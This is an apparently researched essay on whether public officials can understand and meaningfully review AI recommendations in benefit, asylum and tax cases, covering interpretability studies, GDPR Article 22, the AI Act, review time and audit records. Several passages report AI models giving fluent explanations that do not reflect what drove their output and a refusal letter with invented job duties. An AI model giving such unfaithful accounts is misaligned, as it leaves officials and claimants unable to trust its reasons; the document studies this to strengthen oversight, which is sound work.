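# Can officials understand an AI recommendation in the time they have?

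## What an official must understand about an AI recommendation

Public bodies decide many individual cases, such as whether a person gets a benefit, may stay in the country, owes more tax or keeps a licence. Each of these decisions is a case determination. In many offices, software now proposes the outcome, or influences it by scoring or summarising the file, and an official then makes or signs the decision. The software's output is an AI recommendation, whether it is a verdict, score, category, summary or draft letter. The person who must consider it before signing is the reviewing official.

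The arrangement relies on the official to notice a wrong recommendation. To do so, the official needs some understanding of the facts, rules and processing steps that produced it. The kind and amount of understanding needed depend on what the software did and at which point in the case.

### From the file to the signature

*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) maps the points at which AI can enter a claim for unemployment insurance in the United States. The human adjudicator mainly decides whether the claimant earned enough to qualify and whether they lost the job through no fault of their own. Before the adjudicator opens the file, software may already have gathered the documents, turned scanned pages into text, translated and summarised them, grouped the claim with similar ones, and flagged it as suspected fraud. It may then propose a preliminary decision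 on the merits for an official to review. At the far end of the range, the software decides alone. Michigan ran such a system, which falsely accused thousands of benefit recipients of fraud.

Martin and colleagues rank these uses by their probable influence on the outcome, with text recognition near the bottom and preliminary decisions near the top, and argue that scrutiny should rise with the tool's autonomy. That is a sensible way to allocate safeguards, but it is less helpful for tracing an error in a particular case. A misread page can cause an error in the summary, which can carry over into the proposal, and the official may see only the proposal. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor, likewise notes that the output of decision-support systems often depends on a chain of intermediate steps. Where officials rely heavily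 on such output, the briefing advises the public body to treat the system as if it ran on its own and to design the oversight accordingly.

### Coded rules, scores and language models

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. A reviewing official needs to distinguish only three kinds.

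With coded rules, programmers write the policy directly into software. Florida, Texas and California run benefit-eligibility platforms of this kind, and their failures have typically come from wrongly coded rules. An official can in principle read such a rule, but no one can keep track of thousands of intersecting rules. Even a rule that is easy to read can have unintended effects. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

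Statistical scores come from software that has learned a pattern from past cases. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, which is simple enough for auditors to see which facts raise a score. Other scores come from deep neural networks or random forests, whose logic even experts cannot usefully inspect. Rystrøm and colleagues put these two kinds of model in separate classes, but both appear on the official's screen as a number. Both numbers reflect patterns in past cases, which is different from applying the legal test to the present one.

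Language models summarise files, search guidance and draft letters. The UK Home Office uses two such tools in every asylum decision, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026). The public body has usually not trained the model and cannot inspect how the supplier did. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models, told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. A language model will also give fluent reasons for its output on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees those reasons reflect the real basis of the output. This section groups agentic systems, which chain many model steps together and act on other databases, with language models because they mainly give the official more steps to trace.

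Offices combine different kinds of systems. A language model may pull facts out of letters, a statistical model may score them, and a coded rule may turn the score into a recommendation.

### An invented claim

In this invented case, a woman claims a disability benefit meant for people who cannot walk 50 metres without stopping. Her 40-page file includes the claim form, letters from her doctor and an assessor's report. A statistical model gives the claim a score of 0.71, and the software recommends refusal because the score is above the department's refusal threshold of 0.65. In a medical report on page 31, a hospital specialist writes that she has to stop after about 20 metres, which supports her claim. The reviewing official sees the score, the threshold and the recommendation, and can open the file.

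Suppose that the model is a logistic regression. It gives each recorded fact a weight, adds the weights to a total *z*, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0.71 corresponds to a total of about 0.90, and the threshold of 0.65 to about 0.62, so the claim exceeds the threshold by 0.28. Suppose that specialist evidence of a severe walking limit carries a weight of −0.50, and that the software recorded "none" for that item because page 31 is a poor scan. If the item were filled in correctly, the total would fall to 0.40 and the score to 0.60, so the software would no longer recommend refusal.

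### Reconstructing, comprehending and verifying

When people say that an official "understands" a recommendation, they may mean that the official has reconstructed, comprehended or verified it. *Reconstructing* it means working out from the record how the system got from this file to this recommendation. In the invented claim, someone retrieves the inputs, weights and threshold, recalculates the score of 0.71, and sees that specialist evidence was recorded as "none". *Comprehending* it means grasping its basis well enough to say what would change it and whether it fits the case. Here, the official knows that specialist evidence would change the recommendation, and that a score calculated without such evidence does not fit a claimant who has sent some in. *Verifying* it means checking it against the file and the rules. The official reads page 31, compares the 20 metres recorded there with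 the 50-metre test, and concludes that the refusal cannot stand unless something else in the file outweighs the specialist's evidence.

Any of these can happen without the others. If the department replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, which combines the outputs of several hundred decision trees, it could log every input and every tree, and anyone with access could rerun the claim and get exactly 0.71. Reconstruction would be complete, but no official could say which fact decided the claim. Simpler techniques don't guarantee understanding either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

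A rationale can also be clear and false. In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was working as a post-doctoral fellow at McMaster University (Powell, 2026). It said her job duties did not match the Canadian work experience she had claimed. The duties it attributed to her included wiring control circuits and building robot panels (Peoples Gazette, 2026), which she had never done. The refusal letter noted that generative AI had supported the processing and that a human officer had reviewed the case. Accounts of the cause differ. Peoples Gazette quotes a comparison to ChatGPT's fabrications, while Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration-advice site, points to an occupation code quite different from the one on her application. On either account, the reason was easy to understand,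 and checking her application would have shown that it was false.

Adé's refusal was false about the applicant. A rationale can also be false about the system, giving a respectable reason for an output that something else produced. An explanation that reports what in fact drove the output is a faithful one, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found a way to measure how often language models' accounts of themselves come near it. They showed a model a case, such as a patient or an employee described by a handful of facts, and collected its answer and its explanation. Then they took a real case that differed in at most two facts and asked five other language models to predict the first model's answer to it, once without the explanation and once with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

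gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations were informative. But in about 5 to 15% of pairs, and around 7% for the strongest models, all five predictors were wrong when they had the explanation. In one such pair, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

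Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, and the rate may have changed. The predictors were also software, and a language model standing in for the reader can bypass the explanation altogether, according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). The figures therefore don't measure how often an office's own staff would be wrong. They still show that a well-written reason is weak evidence of what drove the recommendation.

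The remaining case is someone who checks a recommendation correctly without knowing how the system works. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this with a maze. Software reports that the maze has a way out and highlights the path. Finding a path is slow, but anyone can trace the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the software found it. The official who reads page 31 is in the same position. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only so far as they allow this sort of check, and they list 29 experimental comparisons in support. In the five where the explanation made the answer checkable, people and software together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the last three they did, but the software's advice and confidence score worked as well without any explanation. Fok and Weld sorted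 the experiments themselves after the results were in, so the pattern is only suggestive, though it agrees with a large experiment from Microsoft Research.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed 3,800 participants models that made identical predictions but differed in how many inputs they used and whether their workings were visible. People who could see the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output, but no better at following it when it was right. Seeing the workings also made people worse at catching the model's sizable mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

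Officials cannot check some recommendations against the file. A score for the risk of future harm to a child, for example, concerns something that has not happened yet. Confirming that something is absent can also be harder than finding an example of it. Fok notes this asymmetry for mazes, where a highlighted path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no exit. In the benefit claim, one page can be enough to throw doubt on a refusal, but an official who wants to confirm that the file holds no evidence for the claimant has to go through all 40 pages.

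### Why time belongs in the definition

That difference between one page and 40 is a difference in reading time, and researchers trying to define an understandable model had to consider time early on. Lipton describes a strict form of transparency called simulatability, in which a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation" that leads to the prediction. Without the time limit, almost any model would qualify, since a person with a calculator could work through a neural network by hand, even if it took several lifetimes. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective.

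He also distinguishes the size of the whole model from the work that one prediction takes. A balanced decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible endings, too many for anyone to learn, but any single claim passes through only ten questions. An official reviewing a claim usually needs to follow only those ten, while an auditor who wants to know how the tree treats claimants in general has to deal with the whole tree.

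Researchers now often use "simulatability" in a slightly different sense, to mean how far an explanation helps someone predict the model's outputs. That version is easier to test, and Mayne and colleagues built their measure on it, but it leaves out time. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the explanation that suits a task depends on factors including how much time the user has, the user's expertise, and whether the user needs the reasons for one decision or the pattern across many. A decision at a hospital bedside needs an explanation that someone can take in quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. The importance of time is hard to dispute in casework, where an explanation that takes 20 minutes to absorb is useless to an official who has ten.

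A claim that officials can understand a system's recommendations is incomplete unless it specifies which officials and how many minutes they have. A competent official needs time to reconstruct, comprehend and verify each recommendation, but staffing, incoming cases and targets limit the time available. A department with excellent records and honest explanations may still give its officials less time than they need.

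### What else oversight takes

An official who fully understands an AI recommendation may still be unable to change the outcome. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight takes four things from a person and no more: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The EDPS restates these conditions more plainly as means to intervene, access to the relevant information, agency, and intentions that fit the role.

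An official lacks the means to intervene if they can tick "disagree" but the refusal goes out anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. Access to information means that the official knows enough about the situation to act well in it, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would lead to. Their knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. The two texts differ slightly on agency. Sterz and colleagues mean that the person can choose a course of action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a job too dull to hold their attention may prevent. The EDPS is more concerned with officials who hold back because they fear the consequences of an override. Fitting intentions means that the official wants to catch the error.

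Sterz and colleagues chart how sixteen factors affect the four conditions for oversight. In their chart, an understandable system helps only with the second condition, access to information. Time pressure reduces that access and, in extreme cases, the means to intervene. The chart is based on argument rather than measurement, and the definitions deliberately leave "sufficient" and "fitting" open for each setting to specify. The four conditions are therefore more useful for identifying what an office lacks than for certifying that it has enough. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the four conditions and adds advice from work psychology, arguing that people are more likely to bring the right intentions to oversight if they find the job motivating and satisfying.

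Two cases in the EDPS briefing show how offices can fail to meet the other conditions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had formal authority to override the category, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. Those advisers' review was nominal, because they signed decisions they could not change even when they had a reason to. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding, at least in theory, to stop a wrong debt notice. Many passed the notices on without proper review because management's targets rewarded the number issued over their accuracy.

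## What the law requires of the reviewing official

The Polish job advisers and many of the Robodebt staff put their names to results that software had produced. Under European data protection law, a decision counts as automated if the person who signs it takes no real part in making it, and the public body then needs separate legal permission for it. An office therefore has to know what counts as taking part before it can decide how to train its officials or how much time to give them.

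### When a signed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as refusing a benefit does. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a specific law authorises with safeguards for the person. Public bodies can rarely use the first two, so they usually need either such a law or a person who takes a real part in the decision.

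Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities set the test for whether a person has taken part in a decision. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), turns the guidelines into questions an office can ask itself. The authority concedes that no one has yet fully defined "meaningful".

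Some organisations have no reviewer. The European Data Protection Board, in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), describes how Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. If the ratings stayed low, it closed the accounts permanently. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022, and the investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority found that Uber had made fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

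A decision is harder to classify when a person makes it after software has almost entirely settled it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled on such a case in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to ask how the score was produced, because the agency would deny having made a decision and the bank would not know.

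The ruling concerned a score that one organisation passes to another, so it does not directly cover a department that scores its own claims. By the same reasoning, though, such a department will struggle to argue that the score was only advice if its officials nearly always sign the refusals that the software recommends. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, since careful officials would also agree often with an accurate system, but the department needs other evidence that its officials look at the file.

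The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst), which uses software to select cases to examine, has had trouble producing such evidence. In advice on this practice, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may select cases by software without a specific law, provided that they first deal with the risk of discrimination and that a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. The government told the lower house of parliament that selections meeting these conditions fall outside the Article 22 prohibition. In August 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) wrote to the tax administration to ask for a plan under which significant consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. A memo on the tax administration's policy response records the authority's concern that such intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the administration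 could not yet show that it did.

In the United Kingdom, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the old Article 22 on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". Organisations may automate significant decisions more freely than in the EU if they provide safeguards, but strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The invented claim rests on medical evidence, so a British department would face those strict conditions if its official's review did not count as meaningful involvement.

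The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, a person has to be involved in every decision, and spot checks on a sample are not enough. One of its chapters, *What is ADM?* (2026), asks organisations to consider whether the system makes a decision about a person, whether that decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. The ICO wants them to consider all three questions together, because an organisation that misidentifies the decision may look for human involvement at the wrong point. Suppose that a score above 0.65 also stopped the claimant's interim payments on the day the software produced it. An official who signed the refusal letter two weeks later would have had no part in the decision to stop the payments.

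The same chapter gives a meeting summary written by generative AI as an example of processing that will usually fall outside the rules. A summary of a claimant's medical evidence is harder to exclude, because an official who reads nothing else bases the decision on the summary alone. In June 2026 the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the parent page of the guidance, still described the guidance as a draft under consultation, so an office that plans to rely on its wording should check for a later version. The ICO also intends to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

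### What the official must know and be able to do

The guidelines on Article 22 only outline the reviewer's job. The EU's AI Act adds detail for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses concerned, which include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. Most tax and licensing decisions are not on the list. Coded rules may also fall outside the Act. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act's definition of AI covers only software that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and a program that merely applies rules written by people arguably does not. Data protection law has no such limit. The ICO points out that even a simple system can make an automated decision.

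Article 14 of the Act applies to the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the overseers must have. Under Article 26(2), the deployer, here the public body that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, notes that the Commission's 2021 proposal contained less on both points.

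Neither duty applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. It also weakened a separate duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate and now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy. This change does not affect Article 26(2), which will still require trained reviewers for high-risk systems.

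Until then, EU offices must rely mainly on Article 22 and national law, which already require more than some of them may expect. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an Austrian administrative court ruled in 2023 that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically. The Dutch authority itself expects reviewers to understand, at least in general, how the system reaches its results. Its test questions for training include which inputs matter most, how often the system makes mistakes, which groups it may flag more often, and how the output changes when certain variables change. An official who can answer the last question for a particular claim comes close to understanding the recommendation.

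The Dutch authority warns that officials without that insight would "essentially have to re-evaluate the entire process". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), which summarises responses to its consultation, reports that some respondents went further. They argue that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the system in terms that people understand. That seems too strong for cases like the invented claim, in which an official can ignore the score and do a real review from the file, though the software would then save no time. The argument is much stronger for a score that predicts future harm to a child, because no file can confirm that prediction.

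The official must also be free to act on what they find. The Dutch authority again cites the Polish job centres, where staff learned from a handbook that the system logged every change they made. A trainer warned them that the ministry would check their corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the software. The authority therefore wants training to assure officials that they can reject an output without negative consequences, although managers may still assess the quality of their work.

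In English law, an official who makes a decision with advice from AI has a further duty, whether or not the decision counts as automated. In a 1976 case about school reorganisation in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Courts enforce this *Tameside* duty only if no reasonable decision-maker could have thought the inquiry sufficient. But the standard may vary with what is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent case which suggests that, when the Home Secretary makes certain decisions to detain migrants, the duty of inquiry is heavier than lawyers had thought.

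The duty does not require anyone to read every page. Ministers have long made decisions from summaries prepared by civil servants, and the Court of Appeal held in 2005 that this is lawful if the summary includes everything the minister must legally consider. The same standard can reasonably apply to a summary or score from software. If the claim form in the invented case mentions a hospital specialist and the software shows specialist evidence as "none", a reasonable official would look for the specialist's letter. If nothing on the screen or the form suggests that a document is missing, the official is easier to defend, and criticism shifts to the department for choosing to rely on a tool that cannot read poor scans.

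For the official who reviews the invented claim, these rules and the Dutch guidance translate into the following list.

| The official must | Source | In the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the system does badly and notice when it malfunctions | AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) | The software can miss evidence on a poor scan |
| Stay aware of automation bias | AI Act, Article 14(4)(b) | Seeing "refuse" first makes it tempting to skip the file |
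| Know what the output means | AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | 0.71 reflects a pattern in past claims and does not measure how far this woman can walk |
| Know what would change the output | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | Specialist evidence would bring the score down to 0.60 |
| Consider all the relevant information | Article 22 guidelines; *Tameside* | Page 31 counts, although the software recorded nothing from it |
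| Be able to reject the output | AI Act, Article 14(4)(d); Article 22 guidelines | The official can award the benefit, and the payment goes out |
| Be able to justify accepting or rejecting it | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | The official can cite the specialist's 20 metres against the 50-metre test |
| Have enough time | Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens | The day's workload leaves room to open the file and read it |

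Article 14(4) also requires that overseers can stop the system. In casework, that power belongs more naturally to a manager, who can suspend the tool after several officials report the same fault. Where both the cases and the software demand specialist skills, the Dutch authority suggests pairing the officials who decide with colleagues who know how to evaluate the system.

### What the person affected may ask for

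The claimant is also entitled to information, but it differs in content and timing from what the official needs. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision may ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The organisation has a month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. The official needs an explanation before signing, and may have only minutes left for the case.

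In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice clarified what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It also found that a complex description of the algorithm, or of every step it follows, is not enough by itself (PPC Land, *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals*, 2026). The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

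If the refusal in the invented claim were automated, the department could not satisfy this ruling by sending the claimant the logistic formula and its weights. It could instead write that it had recorded no specialist evidence, that such evidence would have lowered her score from 0.71 to 0.60, and that the software recommends refusal only above 0.65. She would then know which letter to send again. The words "actually applied" also call for a faithful explanation.

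In April 2026 the Dutch authority issued draft guidance that applies the ruling to different kinds of software. As PPC Land reports, a personal explanation has to cover the data used, the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor, and the link between the data and the outcome. The authority does not accept a language model's account of itself as an explanation. For example, a model may give 3 as the square root of 9 and add that 3 times 3 is 9, but this doesn't show how the model produced the answer. The authority knows of no technique that explains opaque models well enough, and it tells organisations to establish before deployment whether they can meet their duty to explain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using such models for automated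 decisions are unlikely to comply. Organisations may give a shorter explanation to protect a supplier's trade secrets, but they may not refuse to give one.

These rights apply mostly to automated decisions. If an official reviews the case properly, Article 22 no longer applies, and the claimant's right under the GDPR to learn about the software's logic becomes doubtful. A department that improves its review could therefore owe the claimant less explanation of the software.

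Article 86 of the AI Act narrows this gap. It entitles people who consider that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of nearly any high-risk system in Annex III, so an official's involvement does not remove the right. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, and partly for that reason, a researcher at AlgoSoc expects its practical effect to remain limited. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, which campaigned for the article, takes the more demanding view that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026).

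The Digital Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). The law firm Steptoe agrees in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) that the Omnibus leaves unchanged every date it does not specifically address. However, the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a department could argue that it has no high-risk systems in the legal sense until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Annex III already lists benefit systems and that legislators chose not to change Article 86 when they rewrote the timetable. The wording supports either reading, but a department that can already explain its decisions would lose little by accepting the claimant's reading.

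An answer under Article 86 depends on what the official did before signing. It has to describe the role of the AI system, which requires reconstructing how the system reached its recommendation, and the main elements of the decision, which requires knowing why the official agreed. An official who compared page 31 with the 50-metre test can state the reason in a sentence. An official who just clicked "accept" can offer only the software's reason, which may be as false as the one in Kémy Adé's refusal letter. A good letter to the claimant is not evidence of a good review, because software can write the letter too.

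### Canada and France

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that assist an official as well as those that decide alone, so it avoids much of the European argument about the word "solely". The department rates a system's likely impact at one of four levels, and at the two highest a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires departments to train staff to review and explain how the system operates, and to give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why the department reached its decision.

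In France, the Constitutional Council's decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018 allows a public body to automate a decision only if the body has enough command of the processing, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person in detail and in an intelligible form how it handled their case. The Council concluded that an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body's control and validation cannot be the sole basis for an individual administrative decision. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites a scholarly reading of the decision that links human intervention directly to this ability to explain.

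### Whether the law should set a minimum time

None of these laws and rulings sets a minimum time for an official's review. Article 26(3) of the AI Act leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for human oversight, which includes deciding how many officials to employ.

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, addresses time more directly. It writes in its consultation text that the less time a reviewer has, the less meaningful the intervention will be. It asks offices how long reviewers usually get, how many cases they assess a day on average, and whether they have a daily minimum. It gives the example of content moderators on a large social network, who typically had a few seconds for each item and whom the researcher studying them hesitated to call decision-makers at all. The authority declines to name a figure because it holds that there is "no ideal time unit".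 The time needed depends on the context, and a decision with milder consequences may need less. It advises offices to find out before the system goes live how much time their own reviewers need, by going through the process with them several times, using synthetic cases if necessary.

The final guidance of July 2025 kept the same approach. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists manageable workloads among the guidance's requirements. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens acknowledged in its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that time constraints can affect the outcome of a decision. But it presents the guidance as practical help, so an official could cite it against a manager's quota only as advice.

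That weakness is the best argument for a legal minimum review time. Each office can interpret "enough time" to suit its backlog. With a fixed minimum, an official could refuse an impossible quota, and an auditor could check compliance against the case-management system's timestamps. A minimum would also put responsibility on the people who control the workload. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation warned that organisations may blame individual reviewers for errors that stem from wider choices. An official who has six minutes for a 40-page file has nine seconds a page, and it would be unfair to blame that official for missing something in it.

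A single minimum review time would nonetheless suit casework badly. A minimum long enough for a 300-page claim would waste time on a three-page one. Managers under pressure might treat the minimum as the normal allowance. Officials could meet it by leaving a file open without reading it, and the timestamps would look the same. Slower review would also lengthen the queue, and claimants may go without money while they wait. A compulsory delay would not help someone whose claim the official was about to approve anyway.

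The objections are convincing against a single minimum time for all cases, but they do not justify leaving the time to each office's discretion. A law could require every public body to measure the time needed for each type of case, publish the result, and justify any workload that allows less. If a body could not do so, the law would presume that its review was not meaningful. Britain could introduce this presumption without a new Act of Parliament, because Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation when a decision does or does not have meaningful human involvement. In the EU, the natural place to record the measurements is the data protection impact assessment, which organisations must usually complete before introducing such a system. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens already recommends including the results of tests with reviewers in the assessment. A regulator could then compare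 the measured times with the reviewers' daily quota.

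## Keeping a record from which the recommendation can be reconstructed

In the invented claim, an ordinary case file would hold the claimant's 40 pages and the refusal letter. An appeal officer could not tell from either that the software had found no specialist evidence. If the department had since bought better text-recognition software and ran the claim again, the software would read page 31, the score would be 0.60, and nobody could explain the original 0.71. To reconstruct a recommendation, the officer needs a record that the system made at the time.

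Early systems often made no such record. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes American benefit systems that cut or ended payments without explanation. People struggled to challenge these decisions because the systems lacked audit trails that could help uncover the reasons.

### What to store

The table lists what the department needs to store for each recommendation. The entries are for a case in which a language model pulled the medical facts from the letters and the official accepted the refusal.

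| Item | Reason for storing it | In the invented claim |
|---|---|---|
| Input data as the system saw them | The system may have misread the file | Specialist evidence "none"; no text extracted from page 31 |
| Source of each input | Someone can check it and correct it | A page number for every fact taken from the file |
| Version of the rules or model | The current version may give a different result | Model 3.2, with its weights |
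| Thresholds | The department can move them without changing the model | Refuse above 0.65 |
| Prompt and settings | Small changes to either can alter a language model's text | The instruction to list all medical evidence, and the model's name and settings |
| Full output | The screen may show only part of it | 0.71, "refuse", and a warning that page 31 was hard to read |
| The official's screen | The official could react only to what was on it | Score, threshold and recommendation, but no warning |
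| The official's actions and reasons | They are the evidence that a review took place | Opened pages 1 to 12, accepted after six minutes, gave no reason |

The first item is easy to store badly because "None" could mean that the software read every page and found no specialist's report, or that it could not read one of the pages. Only the extracted text shows which of these happened. Noting the source of each input also lets staff correct a mistake where it began. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law on automated decisions, describes an act that requires data-sharing partnerships to correct errors in source files and report them to the organisation that supplied the data.

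The department can store each version of the model once and put only the version number in each case record, provided that it never overwrites an old version. Dutch courts similarly treat case-specific and shared data differently. According to Verboeket and van den Brink, a public body must make clear what choices it made about the data specific to a case, but it has to hand over the standard data behind all cases only if someone needs them for an appeal.

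If the department asks officials to record a reason only when they disagree with the software, overriding a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. This may discourage officials from overriding, as logging changes seems to have done in the Polish job centres. The department should ask for a short reason whether they accept or override the recommendation.

The record has to last as long as anyone can challenge the decision. From December 2027, Article 26(6) of the AI Act will require public bodies that use the high-risk systems in Annex III to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is short for a benefit dispute. But the record contains medical evidence, and the GDPR limits how long an organisation may keep personal data. A sensible retention period would run until the appeal deadline and continue while any challenge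 is open.

### Replaying rules, scores and language models

Coded rules give the same result whenever they run on the same inputs. To reproduce a past result exactly, the department needs the version of the rules in force at the time and every value they looked up, such as the benefit rate or an entry in a tax database, because both the rules and those values change.

A statistical score is just as repeatable if the department has frozen the model and the inputs. Freezing the model means keeping its weights and the steps that turn a file into numbers, such as how the software treats a missing answer. Suppose the department retrains the model a month after the refusal, and the starting value the model gives every claim falls by 0.35. The same inputs would then total 0.55 instead of 0.90 and score 0.63, just under the threshold. An appeal officer who reran the claim on the retrained model would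 wrongly conclude that the software had never recommended refusal.

Language models are harder to replay. They write by repeatedly calculating how probable each possible next word is and then choosing one. Most services choose partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero the model always chooses the most probable word, but the text can still differ between runs. Computers round their sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and the order may depend on how many other requests the supplier's machines are handling. If two words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the text may then change too. A department that runs the model on its own machines can prevent this, but the model will usually run more slowly. If the department rents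 the model, the supplier may also update or withdraw it.

The department must therefore keep the original text of the summary. Suppose nine in ten summaries would mention the specialist's 20-metre finding, but the official got one that left it out. A rerun at the appeal would probably include the finding, and the official would seem to have ignored evidence that was never on the screen.

The department also needs a record of the passages the model received. Many tools first search the file or the guidance and pass only a few extracts to the model. With those extracts, the department can tell whether the search missed page 31 or the model received it and left the finding out. The same record could help settle what went wrong in Kémy Adé's case. If the text that reached the model already contained the wrong occupation code, the error began earlier in the process. If it contained only her real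 duties, the model probably invented the robot panels.

### Why a replay does not explain the output

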